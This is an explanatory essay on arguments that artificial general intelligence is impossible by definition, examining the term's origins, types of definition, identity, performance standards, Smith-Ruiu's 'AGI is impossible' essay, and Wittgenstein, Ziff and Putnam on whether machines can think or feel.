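# Arguments that AGI is impossible because it is defined as being human

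## What does it mean to say that AGI is impossible by definition?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to an artificial system with broad intelligence, unlike a program that can only play chess. OpenAI and other companies say they want to build one. Researchers disagree about how broad its intelligence must be and how to measure that breadth. Most disputes about AGI concern when it will arrive or whether it would be safe, but a smaller group of arguments holds that AGI is impossible because of what the term means. The simplest of these is that AGI means a full human mind and a machine is not a human, so AGI cannot exist.

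That argument opens with an identity definition, which counts a system as AGI only if it is a human being or an exact duplicate of one. Its proponents may have discovered something about the world, or they may have chosen to use a word in a certain way. If they have made a discovery, companies trying to build AGI are spending their money on something impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, but if they have only chosen a definition, every machine that people have hoped for or feared is as possible as before and will need another name.

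Contracts and laws also depend on how AGI is defined. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that, under terms Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025, Microsoft keeps the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must verify the declaration. If "AGI" in that agreement meant a human being, no panel could verify the declaration. The computer scientist Pei Wang, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, thinks that no regulation could fit all the definitions in circulation.

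Discoveries can lead people to change how they use words. Robb's *On definitions* gives the example of "planet". Ptolemaic astronomers used the word for bodies that wander across the sky around a fixed Earth, so by their definition the Earth could not be a planet. Later astronomers changed their use of the word to include the Earth because they had learned something about how it moves.

### Where the term comes from

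The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud, a physicist then at the University of Maryland, feared that two technologies would let states build up weapons so fast that nuclear deterrence might stop working. One was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble products, and copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. The other was AI that could run mines, factories and armies without people. He called it "advanced artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and do nearly any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

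This definition uses the human brain as a standard of performance, and a system need not be a brain to meet it. Horsepower similarly compares an engine's output to a horse's without requiring the engine to resemble a horse. Gubrud added that such systems might be modelled on the brain but did not have to be, and that they did not have to be "conscious" either, so long as they could do the job. He expected real ones to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to develop in unexpected forms.

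The term spread by another route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he knew this was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives, and the book came out under that title in the 2000s. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years after he had started using the term.

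Goertzel had also considered "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same thing. One drawback was that philosophers already used the term for a thesis, named by John Searle, about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence" recalled the g factor of psychology, a common factor that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel conceded that "general" was an awkward word, since no real intelligence will ever be totally general. Goertzel (2007) described an AGI system to an audience by listing its capacities: it can reflect on itself, learn creatively and adapt.

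Some people who adopted the term may have wanted something closer to a human. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted to return to its original goal. The magazine describes that goal as "broadly capable, humanlike machines", and "humanlike" is a stronger word than any in Gubrud's definition.

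### Three kinds of definition

Whether "AGI means a human mind in full" can be true or false at all depends on what kind of definition it is.

A reportive definition is a claim about how people use a word, so it can be wrong. Hitchcock's *Definition*, a practical guide to the subject, gives the example of someone who reports that the French word *fastidieux* means "fastidious", when French speakers use it to mean "tedious". The evidence for a reportive definition is what people say and write, and dictionary makers now look for it in collections of as many as 14 billion words.

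A stipulative definition is a decision to use a word in a certain way. Hitchcock quotes a contract between two companies in which "business day" means any day except weekends and the days on which banks in New York or New Jersey may close. This definition may suit its purpose well or badly, but it is neither true nor false, so a shop that opens on Sundays does not refute it. People do need the standing to stipulate a definition, however. The two companies can decide what "business day" means in their own contract, but not for everyone else in New York.

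Stipulating what a word means makes some statements certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) uses the invented word "raimex" to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Given that meaning, "raimexes are rational" is necessary and certain, and we can know it without examining any raimexes or finding out whether they exist.

An operational definition ties a word to a test or measurement. For example, body temperature can be defined as roughly the number an electronic thermometer shows after being held under the tongue, with the mouth closed, until it beeps. The idea originated with the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wrote in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Hitchcock thinks Bridgman went too far, because a reading under the tongue is only one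 way to find a temperature. He also thinks most operational definitions combine report and stipulation. The thermometer's readings have to match what people already meant by body temperature, which is the report, while the choice of instrument is stipulated. Most of the definitions of AGI that researchers have designed for testing machines also combine the two.

If "AGI means a human mind in full" is a stipulation, it cannot be false, and "no machine is AGI" is then certain in the same way as "raimexes are rational". If it is a report of how people use the term, it needs evidence from usage since 1997, including Gubrud's and Goertzel's own explanations. It does not look much like an operational definition, though someone could turn it into one by using a blood test to check whether a candidate is human, without asking it any questions.

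Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term "AGI" creates an "illusion of consensus", because people use it as though everyone meant the same thing, when researchers hold very different views of what AGI is and what working towards it would involve. They collect other people's definitions and decline to offer their own. If they are right, an accurate report of how "AGI" is used would have to list several senses, as a dictionary does for "bank".

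People sometimes present a proposed definition as a report of how a word is used. Hitchcock's example is the novelist Ayn Rand, who wrote that the dictionary definition of "selfishness" is concern with one's own interests. In the dictionaries he consulted, the word means caring only or primarily for oneself, or putting oneself before others. By leaving out that qualification, Rand turned the name of a vice into something she could recommend. Her definition is false as a report. It might have merit as a proposal, but then she owes the reader reasons for adopting it. A complaint of this kind is part of the charge that the identity definition begs the question, meaning that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would accept the definition.

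### Three senses of "impossible"

Some things are impossible because their description contradicts itself. For example, we don't need a survey to know that there are no married bachelors. This kind of impossibility hardly restricts what anyone can do. A bachelor can still marry, but he will no longer be called a bachelor.

A perpetual motion machine is impossible in another way. The description makes sense, and people have drawn up plans for such machines, but physicists rule them out because they would break the laws of thermodynamics. Other things are mathematically impossible, such as constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with only a ruler and compass. The proof works by deriving a contradiction, but nobody could have found that contradiction just from the meanings of "square" and "circle". Able people attempted the construction for some two thousand years before it was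 proved impossible in 1882.

People also call something impossible when it is only beyond present methods and may become possible later. Powered passenger flight was impossible in this sense in 1850, because no engine of the time produced enough power for its weight.

A working aeroplane disproved the claim that flight was impossible, and a working perpetual motion machine would do the same for perpetual motion, once physicists had checked it for a hidden power source. But no man could disprove "there are no married bachelors", because every man is either unmarried or not a bachelor.

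The three-sentence argument concludes that AGI is impossible in the way that a married bachelor is impossible. Other writers have offered mathematical proofs that AGI cannot exist, and many sceptics hold only that today's methods, such as training large language models on text, will not lead to it. The headline "AGI is impossible" could be used for any of these claims, but they require quite different evidence.

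### Human-level and human-like

Writers often treat "human-level" and "human-like" as synonyms. The Scientific American article on the Microsoft agreement opens with the question of when AI will achieve "humanlike intelligence", but a few paragraphs later the question is how experts would recognise "human-level intelligence".

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, distinguish human-level from human-like intelligence. Human-level intelligence is thinking as well as humans do, by whatever means, while human-like intelligence is thinking through processes comparable to those of humans, however good or bad the results. They call the two logically independent, meaning that a system can have either without the other. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess at or above the human level by searching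 some 200 million positions a second, which no human does. Psychologists have also written programs that do subtraction as schoolchildren do, with the same mistakes in borrowing, and these are human-like but less accurate than a pocket calculator.

Requiring AGI to be human goes further than requiring it to be human-like or to perform at a human level. Subasioglu and Subasioglu want human-like organisation, and they object to definitions based only on performance because a high score does not show how a system achieved it or what to build next. But they want that organisation on silicon chips and say explicitly that living tissue is not required. They also stipulate their definition and do not claim that it captures what the word has always meant. Gubrud required only human-level performance in the work to be done and left the inner workings open.

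"A human mind in full" could mean a standard of performance, a way of working, or actually being a human. The premise "a machine is not a human" completes the argument only under the last reading. The other two also require a premise about what machines can do.

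## How does impossibility follow once AGI is defined as a human?

The argument from the identity definition is short enough to write out in full:

1. Anything that is AGI is a machine.
2. Anything that is AGI is a human being.
3. No machine is a human being.
4. So nothing is AGI.

Premise 1 comes from the word "artificial". Premise 2 is the identity definition, leaving aside exact duplicates for the moment. The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Anything that was AGI would be a machine by premise 1 and a human being by premise 2, but by premise 3 nothing is both, so nothing is AGI. In logical notation, with G for "is AGI", M for "is a machine" and H for "is a human being", ¬∃x Gx follows from ∀x(Gx → Mx), ∀x(Gx → Hx) and ¬∃x(Mx ∧ Hx).

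A valid argument can still have a false premise. The argument about AGI has the same form as this one: vegetarian sausages contain no meat, all sausages contain meat, and nothing can both contain meat and contain no meat, so there are no vegetarian sausages. The second premise is false as people ordinarily use the word "sausage", because they also apply it to the meatless kind that supermarkets sell.

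The argument doesn't depend on how computers work. Its premises don't mention processing speed, training data or test scores, so it would apply equally to a computer built in 1950 or in 2050. Success or failure in AI research wouldn't make it stronger or weaker.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "machine" means. Some philosophers call the human body a machine because it runs on physics and chemistry, and in that sense the premise is false. For the premise to be true, "machine" has to mean something that people have built. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a human being, but this supports only the conclusion that there is no AGI yet. To show that AGI is impossible, the argument needs the stronger premise that nobody could ever build a human being.

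### Being the same thing and being alike

People use "the same" for two relations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* calls qualitative and numerical identity. Things are qualitatively identical to the extent that they share properties, so two poodles are more alike in this sense than a poodle and a Great Dane. Numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself. Two neighbours who have "the same car" need one parking space if the car is numerically the same and two if it is only qualitatively the same.

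According to Leibniz's law, if x and y are one and the same thing, then everything true of x is true of y. Philosophers widely accept this as a logical truth, according to Simons (1998), in *Identity of indiscernibles*. A detective can therefore rule out a suspect by finding a difference between the suspect and the culprit. If the burglar was in Paris at midnight and the butler was in London, the butler is not the burglar.

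The same reasoning distinguishes a machine from any particular human. Suppose that a machine came out of a factory and that a woman called Maria did not. The machine then has a property that Maria lacks, so it is not Maria. If no human came out of a factory, the machine is not identical to anyone else either. It is therefore not a human, because every human is identical to some human, namely themselves.

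The difference has to lie in the thing itself, not just in its name. People called the painter Barbarelli "Giorgione" because of his size, and they didn't call him "Barbarelli" for that reason, but both names refer to the same man. The argument about the machine relies on a difference of the right kind, because coming out of a factory is part of an object's history whatever anyone calls it.

However, numerical identity with a given human is far too strict a definition of general intelligence. Suppose that having general intelligence meant being numerically identical to Maria. Tom was born in a different town from Maria, so by Leibniz's law he is not Maria and would not have general intelligence. The same reasoning excludes every other person on Earth, as well as the machine.

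A defender could reply that general intelligence means being identical to some human or other. This definition includes Tom, but it only restates "being a human" and does not explain what makes something a human. The defender still has to name something Maria and Tom share, such as human ancestry or the way their brains work, and then show that nothing people build could have it.

Exact likeness would not make two things one, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* recounts a 1952 thought experiment in which the philosopher Max Black imagined a universe containing only two iron spheres with the same diameter, colour and temperature. If such a universe is possible, two things can share all their qualities and still be distinct. A perfect copy of Maria would likewise be a second person. So anyone whose definition of AGI includes exact duplicates of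 humans is requiring likeness rather than numerical identity, and must decide how much likeness is enough.

### From the strictest definition to the loosest

The strictest workable definition is that AGI must be a member of the human species. AGI is then impossible if nothing people build could belong to the species. One way to guarantee this is to make ancestry part of being human. Some philosophers hold that ancestry is essential to an individual. *Identity* (Williamson, 1998) points out that, on this view, the actual child of one couple could not have been the child of a different couple. A defender could extend the idea from individuals to the species and require human parents. Then nothing built could be human, and the argument would succeed. But the same requirement implies that a person whom chemists assembled from raw materials, with an ordinary human body and brain, would lack general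 intelligence only because they had no parents.

A defender who finds that hard to accept might instead define AGI as a living duplicate of a human, with the same kind of body and brain, whatever its origin. But then the assembled person is a counterexample. She is artificial in the ordinary sense because people made her, and as a duplicate of a human she meets the definition of AGI. Nobody can make such a person today, and perhaps nobody ever will, but the description does not contradict itself as "married bachelor" does.

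The defender can restore the contradiction by defining "artificial" as "non-biological". AGI would then have to be a non-biological living thing, which could not exist. But "artificial" sometimes only describes how a thing was made. Although artificial flowers are not flowers, artificial diamonds are diamonds made in a laboratory. Defining "artificial" as "non-biological" also makes "intelligence" irrelevant, because an artificial living duplicate of an earthworm would be impossible for the same reason.

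A looser definition includes an exact emulation of a human brain, a program that reproduces how the brain works inside, for instance by simulating every neuron and the signals between them. An emulation on silicon chips isn't biological, so defining "artificial" as non-biological no longer produces a contradiction. The argument for impossibility now needs the premise that no computer could exactly reproduce the workings of a brain. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue for a premise of this kind on mathematical grounds, but definitions alone can't establish it. A defender of the argument also has to say how exact the copy must be. Maria's brain changes slightly from one week to the next, and she still has general intelligence. If small differences don't matter in Maria, it is not clear why they should matter in a copy of her.

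AGI could also be defined by human experience rather than by the human brain. It would then be impossible if no machine could experience anything, a claim that belongs to the dispute about whether minds need biology. A weaker premise would also make it impossible, namely that a machine's experience, if it had any, would not be human. Li (2018) offers some support for this premise in *Theory of Cognitive Relativity*, proposing that the way an agent perceives the world strongly constrains the world it can experience. Li's examples include honeybees, which navigate by polarised light that humans can't see directly, and snakes, which detect the heat of their prey. A machine with radar and no sense of taste might have experiences that no human could imagine.

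But Li does not conclude that AGI is impossible. He wants researchers to build AGI that differs from humans, and he regards human-like AI as mere imitation. His principle also applies to people, since someone blind from birth perceives the world differently from someone who can see. Anyone who defines AGI as requiring human experience therefore has to allow for variation among humans, and then explain why a machine with cameras for eyes and microphones for ears would fall outside that range.

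Many researchers use a term other than "AGI" for a machine with experience. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, a 2025 survey, reserves "strong AI" for systems with real mental states and subjective experiences, such as desires and emotions. It uses "AGI" for systems with broad cognitive abilities, although it includes a degree of self-awareness among those abilities.

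The remaining definitions concern only what a system can do. One requires AGI to be able to do whatever any human can do. Under that definition, AGI is impossible only if there is some human task that no machine can do. This premise is easy to defend if the tasks include donating blood, but including such a task reintroduces the requirement of a human body. Most people who define AGI avoid this by counting only intellectual or cognitive tasks.

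Even with that restriction, no human could pass. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people confuse two ideas of human generality. One is the wide range of things an average educated adult can do, such as planning and recognising objects. The other is the range of humanity as a whole, which can produce specialists in medicine, mathematics, plumbing or chess. No single person has all those specialisms. If general intelligence means being able to do whatever any human can do, then neither Maria nor Tom has it, just as when it meant being identical to one person.

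One defence of the collective standard is that human intelligence is itself collective. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) argue in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* that human intelligence is social and embodied and does not work mainly in isolated individuals. This is a reason to compare a machine with a society, but a machine could then fall short of the standard and still be more capable than any person who has ever lived.

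The mathematician David Bachman suggested a premise about machines that would make AGI impossible under such a definition. In 2026 he defined AGI as the ability to do anything a human might do at a computer terminal, and wrote that he thought it possible. He changed his mind a week later in *Why AGI is impossible*, written under the name profbachman. Developers train AI models partly by rewarding them for good results, and he argues that this works only if the rewards are consistent. A model told half the time that 1+1=2 and half the time that 1+1=3 would struggle to learn arithmetic. Computer code either does what it should or doesn't, so models have become very good at writing it. Fine art has no agreed standard of quality, so Bachman expects models to learn to produce the average and doubts they will reach the top grade.

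Bachman may be right about art, but his reason concerns a method of training, and he limits part of the claim to "current training paradigms". That makes the task impossible for now, as powered passenger flight was in 1850. Human artists also learn without an agreed standard, so inconsistent judgments from critics can't be an obstacle to every kind of learner. Bachman ends by proposing a narrower definition of AGI that covers only tasks on which professionals agree about what is good and bad, and he no longer calls AGI impossible under that definition.

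On the loosest definition in this series, AGI only has to perform as well as a typical human. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the bar at roughly the median performance of individual humans today. The word "today" matters because people become more capable as they get better tools and education. Without that limit, humans could in theory match an artificial superintelligence at any task by building one and using it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a somewhat higher standard, the versatility and proficiency of a single well-educated adult.

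*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is not a well-defined standard, because people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools. This is a reason to specify which humans and which tasks, but it does not show that machines will fall below every standard someone might specify. To prove that AGI is impossible under this definition, a sceptic has to show that every machine will always do worse than the median person at something on the list.

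### A machine that beats the experts

Imagine a machine that does better than human experts on every cognitive task. It proves theorems that mathematicians cannot, diagnoses illnesses more accurately than doctors and writes novels that critics prefer to those of human novelists. It consists of chips in a warehouse and is not alive. The definitions give these verdicts on it:

| AGI must be | Is this machine AGI? | What settles the question |
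|---|---|---|
| A member of the human species | No | Its origin |
| A living duplicate of a human | No | Whether it is alive |
| An exact emulation of a human brain | Only if its builders copied a brain | Its inner workings |
| A mind with human experience | Unknown | What it experiences, if anything |
| Able to do whatever any human can do | Yes, if only cognitive tasks count | Which tasks are on the list |
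| As good as a typical human | Yes | Its results |

The first two verdicts would also apply to a toaster, because it has no human ancestors and isn't alive. We can reach both verdicts before switching the machine on, and neither indicates what it can do. A newborn baby has general intelligence on either of the two strictest definitions, although it can't yet do any of the tasks that the machine does. We therefore can't infer from "this machine is not AGI" whether the machine could replace a doctor.

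Performance definitions can be disputed too. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They dismiss the idea that such intelligence requires a body as anthropocentric bias. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story replied that their own definition is anthropocentric. If controlling one's limbs is a cognitive task, a disembodied alien might be intelligent but lack general intelligence as they define it. The imaginary machine in the warehouse would have the same problem unless someone gave it a robot body.

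The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the same page, would not call the machine intelligent based on its results alone. A large enough look-up table, which stores a suitable answer to every possible typed question, could match a human's answers without being intelligent. Maudlin thinks we should ask whether a system produces its answers in a way appropriately similar to ours, but he does not require it to be human, or even to come from Earth. He would find it much more plausible to infer intelligence from behaviour in a silicon-based alien, because the alien would presumably have evolved. So one can reject a definition based purely on performance without accepting the identity definition.

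### "AGI is impossible" in The Hinternet

In 2025 the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu published the essay "AGI is impossible" in his online magazine, The Hinternet. He had asked ChatGPT what AGI was, and it gave a version of a familiar definition, a system "capable of performing any intellectual task that a human can do". He took this literally and argued that nobody could ever have such a system, or that anyone who claimed to have one would be making an arbitrary decision.

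His main example was language. As of March 2025, ChatGPT helped him a great deal with Russian and Latin but did badly with Chuvash and Karakalpak, two Turkic languages. It repeated information he had just given it, or gave him Turkish examples and presented them as Chuvash or Karakalpak. About 870,000 people in a province of Uzbekistan speak Karakalpak, so speaking it is clearly something humans can do, and the ChatGPT of 2025 was therefore not AGI.

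Smith-Ruiu expected AI to handle Karakalpak competently by 2027, so this example alone did not show that AGI was impossible. But Karakalpak blends gradually into neighbouring languages, and there could be a village where it is unclear whether people speak Karakalpak or something else. Speaking as those villagers do is also a human task. He anticipated the reply that engineers could quickly adapt an AI to the village's speech. He answered that, by this reasoning, an AI that knew only English would already be AGI, since engineers could adapt it to Russian. He thought Russian differed from the village's speech only politically, in having an empire and centuries of standardisation behind it.

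Smith-Ruiu then considers languages with only two speakers. Five-year-old twins in a car start calling cows "bows" because they enjoy the look on their mother's face. Two lovers say "cleepy" for "sleepy" as they drift off. He thinks most language is like this, a way of sharing feelings and keeping bonds strong, and that conveying information is a late and specialised use. People invent such games all the time and rarely name them, so nobody could list them as tasks for a machine to master.

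The essay is far from the identity definition, since Smith-Ruiu never requires AGI to be human. He also assumes that people constantly invent private tasks and that no machine could keep up with them. The first premise is plausible, but people can't keep up with all of these tasks either. The twins' father does not know about "bow" if he wasn't in the car, and no linguist knows what the lovers say at night. Smith-Ruiu allows one exception, which is that under universal surveillance, with implants transmitting from people's brains, an AI could learn the rules of every private game as soon as the players did. He thinks this would be the worst outcome of all, but if it is possible, then the machine lacked access to the games rather than the ability to play them.

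A reader, Ethan McCoy Rogers, objected in The Hinternet's comments that Smith-Ruiu's essay exploited an ambiguity by reading "a human" as "any human in the world", so that the machine had to do everything that everyone can do. Rogers took the definition to mean a machine that can do whatever one particular human of reasonable education and competence can do. Such a machine would be revolutionary, he wrote, even if it spoke only standard American English.

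Smith-Ruiu asked whether this particular human would be chosen at random, and what would happen if that person spoke only Karakalpak. Rogers guessed that market demand would decide, and suggested an office worker who spoke a major language such as English or Mandarin. Smith-Ruiu deplored the idea that venture capitalists' interests should determine what sort of things human beings do, and Rogers sympathised. But even if the Karakalpak speaker were chosen, the machine would have to match one person, who speaks one language and knows a limited number of private jokes. That might be difficult, but the essay gives no reason to think it impossible.

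Another reader posted a reply written by ChatGPT, which argued that it would be absurd to deny a machine the title of AGI if it could compose symphonies and solve quantum gravity but could not juggle knives while reciting Virgil in Latin.

In a follow-up in The Hinternet, Smith-Ruiu revised the definition. He now thought that defenders of AGI never really meant a system that can do every intellectual task a human can do, and that they would do better to define it as one capable in principle of learning any such task. AGI would not need to know Karakalpak already. It would only need to work out the grammar when it first encountered the language and learn to communicate in it, as a human linguist might. The same applied to the lovers' private language and the secret rituals of a healer in the mountains of Madagascar.

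He wrote "Alright, fine" and asked why people didn't define it that way consistently. He thought the vaguer wording let them picture human activity as desk work and leave out the healer. He also admitted that his first essay had begun with "any intellectual task" and slipped into "any task", which was why it included the twins, but he did not retract that part. He argued that people do not want to perform intellectual tasks but want things like fame, sex or revenge on a stepfather who said they would never amount to anything. Even a boy who wins a world competition for adding numbers, he wrote, is full of nerves and joy while he does it.

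That may well be true of people, but it does not make AGI impossible under the revised definition. A machine could learn to add four-digit numbers without wanting to win anything. Once the standard is what a system could learn, not knowing Karakalpak or the speech of one village no longer counts against it.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether they concern what a system can do or what it could learn to do. They prefer definitions based on learning, because testing whether a system can already do everything would require an ever-growing list of tests. But "could learn" also needs limits. They report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, considers human brains extremely general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle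 only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A linguist who could learn any one of the world's several thousand languages would not live long enough to learn them all.

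## Is it part of the meaning of "thinking" that only living beings do it?

The people who introduced the technical term "AGI" explained what they meant by it, but "think" and "feel" are far older words whose meanings nobody stipulated. They therefore allow a more careful argument from definition, based on how people already speak instead of a proposed new use. On this argument, competent speakers apply "thinks" only to living beings, or only to beings like us. If that is correct, someone who says that a machine thinks is misusing the word, however well the machine performs.

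### What counts as being like a human?

The usual starting point is section 360 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where an imagined speaker insists that a machine surely can't think. Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement, meaning one that observation could confirm or refute. He writes that people say only of "a human being and what is like one" that it thinks. Long's *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) pairs this with a passage from the *Blue Book*, notes that Wittgenstein dictated to students in the 1930s. People might once have asked whether a machine could liquefy a gas, and they could have found out by trying, but asking whether a machine thinks seemed to Wittgenstein more like asking whether the number 3 has a colour.

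Whether a machine could qualify depends largely on what "like" means here. In section 281, which is about sensation and consciousness rather than thinking, Wittgenstein speaks of a living human being and of whatever "resembles (behaves like)" one. A machine could in principle qualify if behaving like a human being is enough, but no ordinary machine could if the likeness has to include being alive.

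His examples fit either reading. He writes that we can hardly make sense of a stone having sensations, but that the difficulty vanishes when we look at a wriggling fly. A corpse seems "quite inaccessible to pain", although it has a human body and human parents. So the likeness can't depend on species or materials, or the corpse would be a better candidate than the fly. But the fly is also alive and the corpse is dead, so the examples are also consistent with the view that life is what matters.

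Long, who teaches philosophy at the University of North Carolina, thinks it is part of the meaning of "thinking" that only living beings do it. He imagines a toy beetle that runs on a watch battery and crawls realistically across a table. Once we know that it isn't a real beetle, he argues, its movements give us no reason to think it feels anything. The philosopher Oswald Hanfling drew the opposite conclusion from Wittgenstein. In his view, a science-fiction android that talked, lied and took offence as we do would be enough like us that we would need words such as "thinks" and "feels" in dealing with it.

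Section 360 is a problem for the view that only living things think, because Wittgenstein goes on to remark that we also say dolls and spirits think, and neither is alive. He explains the case of dolls in section 282, where he calls talk of a doll's pain a secondary use of the word, which children can make only because they know how people use it of each other. But people who believe in ghosts aren't playing when they say ghosts think. They can be wrong about ghosts and still use the word "think" correctly. As a description of how people use the word, then, "only living things think" already has an exception.

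Long admits that these passages rely on intuitions that not all philosophers share, and that quoting them doesn't settle the question. I don't think the passages were meant to settle it.

 

### From "alive" to "feels"

The American philosopher Paul Ziff turned the appeal to usage into a short deductive argument in "The Feelings of Robots", which the journal *Analysis* published in January 1959:

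1. Only living creatures can literally have feelings.
2. Robots are mechanisms and not organisms, so they are not living creatures.
3. So robots cannot literally have feelings.

Ziff's evidence for the first premise was linguistic. He held that "feels tired" goes only with expressions for living creatures, so "the robot feels tired", taken literally, is a contradiction. *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel* (Long, 1994) quotes his remark that there could be "a broken-down robot but not a dead one". Ziff treated other verbs the same way, holding that robots may calculate without literally reasoning, take things without literally borrowing them, and voice apologies without making any.

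This is a better argument than the one from the identity definition. It requires a thing to be alive, but not human, to have feelings, so it doesn't rule out dogs, octopuses or any living Martians. Okamoto (2018) also points out, in "'The Feeling of Robots' debate", that Ziff's argument relies on no specific technological premise, so progress in AI since 1959 doesn't refute it. Two replies appeared in *Analysis* in April 1959, J. J. C. Smart's "Professor Ziff on robots" and Ninian Smart's "Robots incorporated".

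The second premise is true of the robots built by 1959, but not of everything people might make. William Lycan argues in the National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) that machines could have experiences. Long discusses one of Lycan's examples, a man called Hubert whom scientists assemble from billions of synthetic human cells. Long defends Ziff's conclusion but accepts that Hubert could have a mind, provided the cells form a working organism. He cares whether a thing is alive, not whether somebody made it. An artificial organism with broad intelligence would therefore be possible even if Ziff were right.

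Ziff didn't define "living", so Long uses the features listed in biology textbooks. A living thing is typically an organised system of cells that reproduces, feeds, excretes, grows, responds to stimuli and moves about. Viruses have only some of these features, but Long doesn't see this as a problem because the robots in question are clearly not alive. But a machine that found its own fuel, repaired itself and built its own offspring would have most of these features, though not cells. *Wittgenstein and the Aesthetic Robot's Handicap* (Friedland, 2005) opens with Wittgenstein's remark that the concept of a living being is as indeterminate as that of a language. If so, the meaning of "living" may not determine whether such a machine is alive, and Ziff's argument would then not determine whether it could feel.

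Ziff also argued that because robots are programmed, we can learn about the engineer's psychology from their behaviour but nothing about their own. What a robot does "will depend on the whim of the man who makes it", so an engineer could build one that acted tired after lifting a feather. Hilary Putnam answered arguments of this kind in 1964 by imagining a robot that starts out as helpless as a baby and grows up among people. If it invents a joke, its programmer wrote only a system that could learn to make jokes, not the joke itself. Putnam added that if we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and foreseen everything we would ever say, it would be absurd to conclude that we had never been conscious.

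### A decision or a discovery?

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, asks whether the rules of English settle the matter. His test case is Oscar, a robot with the same psychology as a human. Oscar has internal states that affect each other and his behaviour in the way that beliefs, preferences and sensations do in us, and only his hardware is different. Putnam means more by "the same psychology" than similar behaviour, since two people can obey the same psychological laws and still behave differently. When Oscar looks at something red, a switch inside him called flip-flop 72 turns on, which puts him in the state that plays the role of our sensation of red. Putnam puts "sensation" in quotation marks when he writes about Oscar, and then asks whether he could drop them.

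Oscar can say "it looks red" without knowing about his flip-flops, much as ancient Greeks could say it without knowing about neurons. Robot philosophers could argue that "it looks red" and "flip-flop 72 is on" differ in meaning, and then dispute whether a sensation is really a physical state. So the difference in meaning between talk of sensations and talk of physical parts is no reason to classify Oscar differently from humans.

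Putnam then takes up a version of an argument he heard from Ziff in conversation. Suppose that something grows in a garden and looks just like a flower, but turns out to contain gears, miniature furnaces and vacuum tubes. We would call it a clever mechanism rather than an unusual plant, so structure decides whether a thing is alive. Putnam replies with two androids that have the same psychology and serve the same purpose, one made of soft, protoplasm-like stuff and the other of hardware. On Ziff's account, we might have to call the soft one alive and conscious and the hard one a mere machine. Putnam doubts that the meaning of "alive" requires this. He suggests that we judge plants by their structure because they don't do much, but that with animals we give more weight to how they organise their behaviour. These criteria conflict in Oscar's case, which explains why some people find it obvious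 that he is a machine and others that he is alive.

He also compares Ziff's claim with "no bachelor is married". If it were a contradiction to say that a robot thinks or falls in love, English speakers couldn't imagine it, just as they can't imagine a married bachelor. Yet readers of science fiction imagine it easily. Long answers that they may only be imagining an android that simulates thinking or love. Imagination is also a poor guide to what is possible, since able people imagined for centuries that they could square the circle. But Ziff's claim was about the meanings of ordinary words, and if most competent speakers can't find a contradiction even when someone points to it, it probably isn't part of what those words mean.

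Putnam also rejects arguments that Oscar must be conscious. Even if human sensations are brain processes, that doesn't settle whether the word "sensation" also covers the physical states of Oscar, who has no brain. Putnam finds no rule of English that either answer breaks, so he concludes that the question "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". He holds that "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false until we decide whether to treat robots like Oscar as fellow members of our linguistic community.

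To support this, Putnam imagines that the robots build robots of their own, which he calls ROBOTS. A robot philosopher who knows everything about the physical make-up and psychology of the ROBOTS might still wonder whether they have "sensations". Putnam thinks we can see that this philosopher would have nothing left to find out, and that we are in the same position with Oscar.

The analogy is weaker than it looks. Putnam uses "sensation", in quotation marks, for a state that plays a certain psychological role, so a full psychological description settles who has one. But we are asking whether Oscar has sensations in the ordinary sense, and Putnam denies that a psychological role is all such words mean. Suppose a committee decides that Oscar feels nothing, and engineers then take him apart while he begs them to stop. Many people would say that whether the committee was right depends on whether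 Oscar felt pain.

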